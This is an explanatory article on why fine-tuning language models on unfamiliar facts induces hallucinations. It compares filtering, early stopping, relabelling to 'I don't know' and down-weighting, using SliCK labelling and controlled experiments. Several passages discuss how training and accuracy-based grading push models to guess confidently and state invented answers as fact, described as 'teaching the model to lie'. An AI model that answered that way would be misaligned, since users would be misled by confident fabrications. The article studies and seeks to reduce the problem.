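# Filtering unknown examples or stopping early: how to keep fine-tuning from causing hallucination

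## How fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts leads to wrong answers, and the four guards

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text, usually to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. When the fine-tuning examples contain facts that the model did not learn earlier, it may start to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, even on quite different subjects. Developers can guard against this in four fairly simple ways: dropping the unfamiliar examples, stopping training before the model memorizes them, replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know", or giving the examples less weight. All four have drawbacks, and comparing them requires an understanding of what happens during training.

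### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens that come next in the training text more probable. The training text contains more than a trillion tokens, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The resulting model, called a base model, holds a great many facts but is awkward to use. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark on how important the question is, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

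Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a target response that a person or another model has written, and go on training with the same next-token objective. The quantity they try to bring down is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the target. For a prompt x and a target y of T tokens,

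loss(x, y) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the T tokens. If the model gives every target token a probability of 1, the loss is zero; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the base model could have produced the target by itself. A familiar fact and an unheard-of one enter the loss in the same way.

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, that they can return to. The model learns only from the training split of the data. Developers use a separate validation split, which many papers call the "development" split, to make decisions such as when to stop training, and a third test split for the final measurement.

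Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and lost facts comes from closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer short factual questions from its parameters, without documents. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used this format in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* and made sure that no subject or answer in the training questions appeared in the test questions, so the fine-tuning examples could not supply a test answer. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was probably because it made poorer use of what it had learned in pre-training.

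### What counts as an induced hallucination

An induced hallucination is a wrong answer that a fine-tuned model gives to a question the base model could answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Identifying induced hallucinations therefore requires testing the model both before and after fine-tuning.

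A user cannot tell a hallucination caused by fine-tuning from one that occurs because the model never learned the fact. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of an obscure person, and the fine-tuned model gives a wrong year. If the base model never learned the year, fine-tuning did not remove the fact. Errors of this kind begin in pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they arise from ordinary statistical pressure wherever a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. None of the four guards can supply the missing fact, although relabelling may lead the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong year.

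A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied, for instance by misstating a report's main finding in a summary. Researchers call this a faithfulness error and distinguish it from a factuality error, which conflicts with facts about the world; *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Induced hallucinations are a subset of factuality errors, so a test with supplied documents would be a poor way to detect them.

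Gekhman and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model may still hold the answer somewhere in its parameters but fail to produce it, or may have forgotten it altogether. Their definition of hallucination covers both cases.

### The conjecture that training teaches guessing

The idea that SFT might cause such errors predates the experiments. Leo Gao set out an early version in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Behavior cloning means training a model to copy demonstrations, as SFT does with human-written answers. Gao worried that the demonstrator may know things the model does not.

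Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) give an example of this problem in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. A fine-tuning set contains the question "When was John Estes born?" with the correct answer, 1987. The person who wrote the answer knew it or looked it up, but the base model has never come across John Estes. What can the model learn from this pair?

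Gao's answer rests on a small piece of probability. Let h be the fact that the demonstrator knows and the model does not, and let x be the demonstrator's response. A model that imitates the demonstrator without seeing h has to average over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over all values of h.

Sampling a response from P(x) gives the same result as drawing a value of h from the model's prior beliefs and then responding as if that value had been observed. For John Estes, the model picks a plausible year and states it as confidently as a verified fact. Gao added that nothing in the output marks the year as a guess.

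The same pressure appears in the loss. Suppose a year is a single token and the model considers a hundred years equally likely. If all its probability goes to those years, the loss is log 100, or about 4.6. If half of it goes to "I don't know", each year gets half as much and the loss rises to about 5.3. Training therefore favors guessing over admitting ignorance well before the model has stored the year 1987. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which models tend to learn the form of a task before its new facts, and meanwhile lower the loss with made-up answers of the right form.

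John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wider audience in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The news site The Decoder reported that Schulman compared the facts inside a pre-trained model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and described fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the graph contains the answer to a training question, the example teaches the model to read it out, but if the answer is missing, the example teaches the model to respond anyway, even if the target answer is true. Schulman saw a practical difficulty in that the people who write fine-tuning examples usually don't know what the model knows. He expected the same trouble when a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, a common and cheap way to obtain training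 data.

Goldberg made the argument more fully in the same month, claiming that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". He limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, and excluded tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer is in the prompt. When a model is trained on a question whose answer it does not know, Goldberg thought it may memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or generalize from them and learn to make things up. He concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is scored on them, because they cannot know in advance which answers the model knows. Developers who filter or relabel examples try to get around this problem by estimating what the model knows.

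Some readers who commented on Goldberg's post were not persuaded. One called the arguments "handwavy" and pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where supervised models hallucinated less than both their base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only at the largest model size. In a further comment, a reader argued that if fine-tuning updates all the parameters, it also writes the new fact into the model, much as pre-training does, and asked why it should teach guessing when pre-training does not.

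These objections were reasonable in 2023, when the conjecture had a plausible mechanism but very little measurement to support it. A year later, Gekhman and colleagues ran a controlled experiment and found that wrong answers increased as the model memorized the unknown examples. This result supports the general warning but fits poorly with Goldberg's view that memorizing a pair does no harm.

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg explain why a model would invent answers to questions it knows nothing about, but this doesn't by itself explain induced hallucinations, which are errors on questions the model did know. Gekhman and colleagues think the model likely learns a general habit of answering without drawing on its stored facts, and that this habit spreads to questions where the stored fact would have served. Kaplan and colleagues instead attribute most of the damage to interference between new facts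 and stored facts about similar names. Developers can put off settling this dispute to some extent, because all four guards keep the model from fully learning the unknown answers, which should reduce the harm on either account.

### The four guards and where each one acts

Suppose the John Estes pair is one of several thousand in a fine-tuning set. Filtering removes the pair before training or, if the target is a long text, removes only the claims the model does not know. With early stopping, the developer leaves the data unchanged and keeps the checkpoint that does best on some held-out measure, even if training continued after it. Relabelling also happens before training, but it keeps the question and changes the target from "1987" to "I don't know". Down-weighting reduces the share that the pair, or some of its tokens, contributes to the loss at every training step.

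A weighted form of the loss shows how closely related they are. Write the total as

L = Σ w_i · loss(x_i, y_i),

where i runs over the examples and ordinary SFT sets every weight w_i to 1. Filtering a whole example sets its weight to 0, and down-weighting chooses a value in between. Relabelling leaves the weight at 1 and replaces y_i. Early stopping changes neither weights nor targets and limits how far the optimizer gets in reducing L.

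The four guards need different preparation. Filtering and relabelling require classifying each example as known or unknown before training starts. If a known example is mistaken for an unknown one, filtering discards useful data, and relabelling trains the model to deny something it knows. Down-weighting can use a graded score instead. Early stopping is the easiest to set up because it doesn't require classifying any training examples, but it works only if the held-out measure detects the harm.

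### Correct, wrong and unanswered

Comparing the guards requires testing them on the same set of questions and counting how many the model answers correctly, how many it answers wrongly, and how many it leaves unanswered, for example by replying "I don't know".

Plain accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly, while another answers 40 correctly and 20 wrongly and declines the other 40. Both have an accuracy of 40 percent, although the first gives three times as many wrong answers. Relabelling is meant to make a model decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, so plain accuracy does not measure its main benefit.

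Some researchers divide by the number of answered questions instead. On that measure the second model scores 67 percent and the first still scores 40 percent. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100 percent. The score means little without the share of questions answered, a form of coverage. Gekhman and colleagues therefore report both when they test relabelling.

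Kalai and colleagues think plain accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination and also part of its cause. Under the usual grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Goldberg had suggested a reward that is high for a correct answer, medium-low for abstaining and strongly negative for an error. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if p − k(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 75 percent.

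Developers have to choose k for each application, and no experiment can settle its value. In a medical assistant, a wrong dose is far worse than a missing one, while guesses are acceptable in a trivia game. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can directly control the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers by changing the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning.

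The three counts also need to be split by whether the base model could answer the question reliably. If it had no information about John Estes, "I don't know" is the desired reply to a question about him. If it answered a question reliably before fine-tuning, the same reply is a lost correct answer, and a wrong reply is an induced hallucination. Evaluations of long answers, such as biographies, count individual claims instead of questions, so a guard can reduce the number of false claims simply by making the answers shorter.

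## Finding out which training examples the model does not know

Filtering and relabelling require a list of the training examples the model does not know. A developer who uses early stopping and wants to watch for induced hallucinations directly needs a different list, of questions that the base model answers reliably and that are kept out of the training data. Developers cannot get either list by inspecting the model's parameters, so they usually ask the base model each question many times and count how often it answers correctly.

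### SliCK: 170 answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues built SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) for short factual questions with one correct answer. They took questions such as "Where was [person] born?" from EntityQuestions, a public dataset built from the Wikidata database, and tested PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on them.

A base model may not respond to a bare question with an answer, so the researchers placed four solved examples of the same form before each question. For instance, a question about one person's job followed four questions and answers about other people's jobs. Because the choice of examples still affected the model's answer, they drew ten sets at random. With each set, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature (T) sets how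 random the choice of tokens is, and greedy answers correspond to T = 0. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) is the fraction of answers that model M generates for question q at temperature T that exactly match the reference answer a. Two of these fractions, one for greedy answers and one for sampled answers, determine the training example's category.

| Category | Condition on P_Correct | In counts | Share of EntityQuestions |
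|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P(T = 0) = 1 | all 10 greedy answers correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P(T = 0) < 1 | 1 to 9 greedy answers correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) > 0 | no greedy answer correct, at least 1 sampled answer correct | 17% |
| Unknown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) = 0 | none of the 170 answers correct | 36% |

An invented example is the question "Where was Ingrid Solvang born?", with the reference answer "Bergen". If seven of the ten greedy answers are "Oslo" and three are "Trondheim", then P(T = 0) = 0/10 = 0, which rules out the top two categories. If three of the 160 sampled answers are "Bergen", then P(T > 0) = 3/160, or about 0.02, and the question is WeaklyKnown. One greedy "Bergen" would have made it MaybeKnown, regardless of the sampled answers. Without the three correct samples, it would have been Unknown, and a developer who filters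 out Unknown examples would have dropped it.

Those three hits could be luck. A model that has never come across Ingrid Solvang may still sometimes say "Bergen" because the name looks Norwegian. If it does so 2 percent of the time, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one hit in 160 is 1 − 0.98^160, or about 96 percent. Questions with easily guessed answers will therefore rarely be labeled Unknown. In the training split, about 5 percent of the questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53 percent of those asking where a person was born. PaLM 2-S may well know more about countries than about birthplaces, but there are also far fewer countries to guess from, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

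### How far to trust the labels

There is no list of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues had to check their labels indirectly. If a model doesn't know the answer to a test question, it should still get the question wrong after fine-tuning, since the training data do not contain the answer. They fine-tuned five models on different mixtures of categories, and none answered more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly, even after training to convergence. Accuracy on the other categories followed the expected order. At the early-stopping checkpoint, the five models answered 95 to 99 percent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, 53 to 70 percent of the MaybeKnown and 6 to 14 percent of the WeaklyKnown.

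Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were more or less specific than it. These grading mistakes can only make a known fact look unknown. An occasional paraphrase does little harm, since a question is Unknown only if all 170 answers fail, but a model that always writes "USA" where the reference has "United States" would be marked wrong every time.

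The number of prompts also affects how accurately examples are labeled. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions labeled Unknown, which means that more known facts had been mislabeled.

They also considered inventing facts, which would have removed any doubt about whether the model knew them. But a false birthplace for a real person may contradict something the model has already learned, and an invented person poorly represents the more common case in which the model knows some facts about a person but lacks one detail. They therefore preferred to use real facts and accept a small labelling error.

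Asking the model whether the reference answer is correct takes much less compute, because one call replaces 170. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the score, called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where models used it to judge their own answers. Gekhman and colleagues applied it to reference answers and treated question-answer pairs below a cut-off as Unknown. When they compared the methods at cut-offs that put the same share of test questions in the Unknown group, the fine-tuned model answered far more of the P(True) group correctly. P(True) had therefore put more known facts in that group and, because the groups were equally large, had missed more unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues call this comparison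 preliminary, and it covers a single model.

The better labels take 170 calls per question, so Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million calls to label their full dataset. A developer who only wants to separate known from unknown questions can skip many of these calls by stopping at the first correct answer, which rules out Unknown, so that only the Unknown questions need all 170.

### Testing the claims inside a long answer

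SliCK does not work directly on a three-paragraph explanation of dark matter, because no sampled answer will match it word for word. Methods for long answers first split the target response into claims, single statements that can be true or false on their own, and then label each claim.

UNIT (Tianyi Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called claim-conditioned probability. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the likelihood that the model assigns to a claim given its context. UNIT treats a claim as unknown if its score is at or below a threshold. The score takes relatively little computation, but Becker and colleagues object that it depends on how the claim is worded and where it appears in the text. For example, "John Estes was born in 1987" and "1987 was the year of John Estes's birth" state the same fact but can receive different scores, because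 the model can use the name to predict the year only in the first sentence, where the name comes before the year.

Becker and colleagues also tested what the base model knows by asking it questions. They used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to split each response into claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and logical steps. The remaining claims include some that the response never states. Writing a haiku, for example, requires knowing that a haiku has three lines. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini wrote five different questions, and the base model answered each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each of the ten answers entailed the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

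Let e_j be the number of entailing answers to question j, and d_j the number of contradicting answers. Under the default rule, which Becker and colleagues write as 2/1/2/1, a claim is known if

e_j ≥ 1 for at least 2 of the 5 questions, and d_j ≥ 1 for at most 2 of the 5 questions.

They required two entailing questions because a single question may reveal the answer by repeating the claim's wording. They allowed two contradicting questions because a vague question can have several right answers, some of which will appear to conflict with the claim.

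Becker and colleagues ran the procedure on 3,467 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. With Qwen 3 4B as the base model, 79.4 percent of the 39,853 claims that depend on stored knowledge counted as known. This share also depends on the rule for counting a claim as known. It fell to 53.6 percent when they required three entailing questions with both answers entailing, and rose to 84.7 percent when they ignored contradictions.

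Their examples show how the rule works. One response stated, correctly, that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy together, so the claim counted as unknown even though it was true, as the rule intends. Another claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but all five questions also asked for the city, and three of them got an answer with the wrong city. The rule allows at most two questions with contradicting answers, so this claim also counted as unknown. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

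Doubtful cases like the Warsaw claim make up 24 percent of the 8,199 claims labelled unknown. Of these doubtful cases, 392 had at least six entailing answers out of ten and failed only because of contradictions. The other 1,575 had no contradicting answers and failed because too few answers entailed the claim. Some of these labels are surely right, since an evasive or irrelevant answer can indicate ignorance. Others came from overly strict grading, as when GPT-5 mini judged answers about "language models" to be unrelated to a claim about large language models.

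GPT-5 mini, which also rewrote the responses, cost about $44, or 1.3 cents per example, mostly for writing the questions. A million similar examples would cost nearly $13,000, plus the computing time for the base model's own answers. Becker and colleagues recommend the procedure as a precise diagnostic tool but think large training sets will need something cheaper.

Monitoring takes less work because a sample of facts is enough. Kaplan and colleagues had a language model pick out the factual examples in Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, and turn them into short questions. They then ran SliCK on the questions and held some out to measure lost facts.

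### Facts the model stores but cannot recall

The sampling tests all measure what a model produces when asked, but a model may store a fact that it fails to produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) and related work look for this "hidden knowledge" in a model's internal representations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looks for it using only the models' answers, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

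To test whether a model stores a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They generated eight responses to each task and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. To count the fact as known, they required the model to reach the same threshold on four questions without the article. Two questions followed the article's direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

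GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet models at this level failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer immediately. When they could write out their reasoning first, the failure rate fell to 11 or 12 percent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of those stored facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-visited pages.

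Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. Smaller models have also stored fewer facts. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four Gemma models in the study, had not stored 23 percent of them. Even so, an Unknown label probably covers both facts the model never learned and facts it learned but cannot retrieve.

Gekhman and colleagues could not have detected the second situation with their 3.2 percent check, because a stored fact that the model still cannot recall after fine-tuning looks the same as a missing one. The difference could matter for training if Schulman was right that examples teach retrieval only when the fact is stored. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues trained models separately on missing facts and on stored but unrecalled ones, so it is unclear whether filtering out the stored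 ones prevents any harm.

Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models could recall 10 to 20 percent of the facts only by reasoning first. If a developer relabels examples as "I don't know" based on the model's immediate answers, training on them may teach the model to decline questions it could have answered with a little reasoning. A model that will reason in use should probably be allowed to reason during labelling too.

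Calderon and colleagues also found that models could recognize answers they could not produce. Most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to supply the answer, but in multiple-choice versions the difference disappeared or even favored the reverse questions. This is another reason to be careful with P(True), which tests whether the model recognizes an answer.

### What a wrong label does to each guard

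When a known example is mislabelled as Unknown, filtering it out does little harm if there are plenty of others like it, although facts nearest the boundary between known and unknown can be worth keeping for training. In a long answer, filtering removes a correct detail that the model could have supplied. Relabelling does more damage, because the model may learn to answer "I don't know" to similar questions that it can answer. Down-weighting does less harm because the example still contributes to training. With early stopping, the mistake affects only the held-out set, where losing one usable question doesn't matter if enough remain.

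An unknown example misclassified as known keeps its original answer and full weight under filtering, relabelling and down-weighting. The model therefore trains on it as in ordinary SFT, and will memorize it if training goes on long enough. Early stopping still offers some protection because it does not depend on how the training examples were labelled. In a held-out set, a question that the base model once answered by luck adds noise, since the fine-tuned model may miss it without having lost any knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by building their main held-out set from HighlyKnown questions only. They also left both middle categories out of training, to separate the effect of new facts from that of half-known ones.

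Developers can choose which of the two errors to risk by moving the boundary between known and unknown. SliCK counts a fact as known after one correct answer in 170, so it rarely labels a known fact as unknown, but it counts lucky guesses as known. Becker and colleagues require the model to recall a fact repeatedly, and the question about Ingrid Solvang, answered correctly in three of 160 samples, would almost certainly fail their test. When they loosened the rule, the fine-tuned model made more correct claims in its long answers, but a larger share of its claims was false.

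For relabelling, SliCK's lenient boundary seems safer, since a wrong "I don't know" is the worse mistake. A strict boundary is better for a held-out set, because a developer can discard doubtful questions without much harm and keep only those the model always gets right. One run of SliCK is enough for both if the developer saves how often the model answered each question correctly, not just the question's category.

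### Why another model's labels will not do

The label of a question can change with the model, which is the M in P_Correct(q, a; M, T). Kaplan and colleagues ran SliCK on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using 20 sets of three examples instead of ten sets of four. They found that 35.6 percent of questions asking for the capital of a place were Unknown, while Gekhman and colleagues found 8.4 percent for PaLM 2-S. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and different splits of EntityQuestions. Taken at face value, though, the figures imply that if a developer filtered Qwen's training data with PaLM's labels, at least a quarter of the capital questions would be ones that Qwen never answered correctly but the filter left in.

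Becker and colleagues tested the same 39,853 claims on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, and 80.7 percent counted as known, close to the 79.4 percent for Qwen 3 4B. The two models could still be missing different facts, so a claim labeled as known for one may be unknown to the other.

Even within one family, a model's size makes a large difference to how many facts it knows. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85 percent of their facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27B version. At least 62 percent of the facts were therefore stored in the large model and missing from the small one. This supports Schulman's worry about training small models on the output of larger ones, because a developer who checks that output against the larger model's knowledge will approve many facts that the smaller model has never learned. The developer has to label the examples using the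 model that will be fine-tuned, and repeat the labelling after switching to another base model or continuing to pre-train the current one.

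## The same data, filtered or stopped early: the controlled comparison

After labeling every question with SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues tested filtering and early stopping on the same training data. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets that differed only in their share of unknown examples, and separately on the same sets with those examples removed. Each run continued long past the point where early stopping would have ended it, so they could compare the two methods throughout training.

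### Training sets that differ only in their unknown share

EntityQuestions covers 24 relations, or kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues chose 12 of them at random. Every training set contained 6,142 questions, and the share of unknown examples ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They kept the size fixed because adding unknown examples would otherwise have increased the amount of training too.

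They also kept the mix of relations constant by taking the same percentage of unknown examples from each one. PaLM 2-S could correctly answer far fewer questions about birthplaces than about countries, so without this rule a set with many unknown examples would have consisted mostly of birthplace questions. Any loss of accuracy might then have come from the change of subject.

Gekhman and colleagues trained all the model's parameters for 50 epochs. With 128 examples per update, each epoch took 48 updates and the full run about 2,400. By the end, the model reproduced every training answer in every set, which they call convergence. They measured accuracy on the development split after each epoch and used the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy as the early-stopping checkpoint. That epoch fell between 5 and 10, or after roughly 240 to 480 updates. They reached the same conclusions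 with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

About a third of the 10,481 test questions were Unknown, and the fine-tuned models got nearly all of these wrong. Accuracy therefore could not rise much above 67 percent, and a score in the low forties should be compared with that ceiling instead of 100 percent. Gekhman and colleagues treated lower test accuracy as a sign of more induced hallucinations.

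This seems fair for two checkpoints from the same run. It is less certain for two different training sets, because a model can also score lower if its examples did less to improve how it uses its existing knowledge.

### Filtered and unfiltered sets at the early stop and at convergence

In the unfiltered sets, accuracy fell as the share of unknown examples rose, regardless of how long training lasted. The early-stopping checkpoint usually scored best and the converged model worst, and the gap between them grew with the share of unknown examples.

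These results alone do not show that unknown examples do damage. All the sets were the same size, so those with more unknown examples had fewer known ones, and the model may have done worse only because it had fewer known examples to learn from. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown examples from each set and training on the rest, without replacing them. A set that was one-quarter unknown shrank to about 4,600 examples, and a half-unknown set to 3,071. Deleting the unknown examples should raise accuracy if they were harmful and make no difference if they were merely useless.

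At the early stop, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered sets had almost identical accuracy. At convergence, models trained on the unfiltered sets were less accurate, and the gap was proportional to the share of unknown examples. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between the early stop and convergence.

In this experiment, a developer who stopped at the right epoch gained almost nothing by also filtering. Early stopping didn't require labeling the training set, but filtering made the choice of epoch much less important.

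Filtering and early stopping both had favorable conditions. The labels used for filtering came from 170 answers per question, and the development questions covered the same 12 relations as the test questions, in the same format. A developer with less precise labels would filter less accurately, and one whose development set contains few factual questions might stop at the wrong time.

Neither filtering nor early stopping makes up for a shortage of known examples. With either method, a model trained on a half-unknown set performs like one trained on only 3,071 known examples. To do better, a developer would have to find more known examples to replace the unknown ones.

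### The model learns the known examples first

The early-stopping result makes sense given which training examples the model had learned by then. Gekhman and colleagues count an example as fitted when the model answers its training question correctly. In the half-unknown set, the model fitted the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. When development accuracy peaked, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The pattern was the same in the other mixtures.

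By the early-stopping point, the model had trained on every unknown example five to ten times and still could not answer most of them. An early-stopped model therefore ends up in much the same state as a filtered one, which was never trained on the unknown examples.

The model probably learns known examples faster because they all teach it to reply to a bare question with a short answer it already holds, so practice on one question helps with the next. Unknown examples have much less in common, and the model has to store each answer separately. Learning that John Estes was born in 1987, for example, does nothing to reveal where Ingrid Solvang was born. Gekhman and colleagues similarly conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use facts from pre-training and is a poor way to add new ones.

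For a while, then, the model has learned the task but few of the new facts, and a developer who stops early needs a checkpoint from that period.

### A regression over the checkpoints

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy changes as the model fits each kind of example. After every epoch, for every mixture, they recorded the test accuracy and the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model had fitted. They then fitted a linear regression to these records:

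accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (fitted known / N) − 8.3 · (fitted unknown / N)

Accuracy is in percentage points, and N is the size of the whole training set, 6,142. The equation accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy across the checkpoints (R² = 0.86). Fitting known examples goes with higher accuracy, and fitting unknown examples with lower accuracy by a similar amount.

If training on the half-unknown set stops early, when the model has fitted all the known examples and 10 percent of the unknown ones, the fitted known and unknown shares of the whole set are 0.50 and 0.05. The predicted accuracy is then 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1 percent. At convergence both shares are 0.50, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4 percent.

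The measured accuracies for this set are in the same paper, where they are the baseline for a test of "I don't know" answers.

| Half-unknown set | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 40.1% | 43.0% |
| Convergence | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Drop | 3.7 points | 4.2 points |

The equation predicts roughly the right drop, although both predicted accuracies are two to three points too low. It does worse when the training set consists entirely of unknown examples. Measured accuracy on that set fell 11.7 points, from 37.5 percent at the early stop to 25.8 percent at convergence. The equation allows a drop of at most 8.3 points, even if the model had fitted no unknown examples at the early stop. The harm may therefore grow faster than linearly when few or no known examples remain.

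The two coefficients also help separate the ways an unknown example lowers accuracy. Suppose a developer swaps known examples for unknown ones in a tenth of the training set and trains to convergence. Predicted accuracy falls by about 1.6 points, 0.7 from having fewer known examples and 0.8 from fitting the unknown ones. Filtering and early stopping can prevent only the 0.8-point loss.

Gekhman and colleagues did not use the filtered sets to estimate the equation. If it also holds for those sets, filtering a half-unknown set should gain about 4.2 points at convergence but only 0.4 at the early stop, again assuming that the model has by then fitted a tenth of the unknown examples. This agrees with the ablation, where filtering made almost no difference at the early stop and a large difference at convergence.

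The regression does not prove that fitting unknown examples causes the errors. Within a run, the number of fitted unknown examples rises from epoch to epoch, but so do other quantities that build up during training, such as how far the parameters have moved from their starting values. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so a high R² is weaker evidence than it would be with independent measurements.

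The ablation is better evidence because Gekhman and colleagues changed the training data directly. Long training alone did not cause the decline. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy after the early stop, but those sets were smaller, so 50 epochs gave the models fewer updates and less opportunity to forget. The set that had no unknown examples to begin with was full size, so the model trained on it received all 2,400 updates, and it also lost very little accuracy.

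### The 2026 replication on Qwen and Llama

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and acknowledged that other models might behave differently. Kaplan and colleagues later rebuilt the experiment with openly available models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Gekhman is an author of both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

Kaplan and colleagues used four relations: a place's country, a place's capital, a work's language and a work's country of origin. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. Accuracy on their held-out HighlyKnown questions measures induced hallucinations more directly than overall test accuracy does.

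In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93 percent. As the model began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78 percent. It stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts it would learn. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and finished at 95.8 percent.

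Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also lost accuracy when trained on the mixture. They answered about 85 or 86 percent of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 95 to 97 percent after training on known facts only. This drop of 11 to 12 points was somewhat smaller than the 1.5B model's.

The 15-point drop is not directly comparable with the 4.2-point drop for PaLM 2-S because the two test sets differ. A third of Gekhman and colleagues' test questions were Unknown from the start, so the model had almost no accuracy to lose on them. PaLM 2-S lost about a tenth of its peak accuracy, and Qwen lost about a sixth. Kaplan and colleagues also trained differently, with a higher learning rate and only 16 examples per update, giving 1,000 updates per epoch instead of 48. These differences may be why their model peaked after one or two epochs, and they mean a developer cannot copy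 the best stopping epoch from one setup to another.

Results were mixed for facts that the base model knew less reliably. On MaybeKnown questions, training Qwen 2.5-1.5B on the mixture reduced accuracy from about 64 to 43 percent, while training on known facts alone left it at about 60 percent. On WeaklyKnown questions, accuracy fell from around 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent after known-only training, but only to about 14 percent after training on the mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on very familiar facts makes the model worse at retrieving weakly known ones. Because their known-only set contained only HighlyKnown examples, this drop may come from leaving out the partly known facts rather than from removing the unknown ones.

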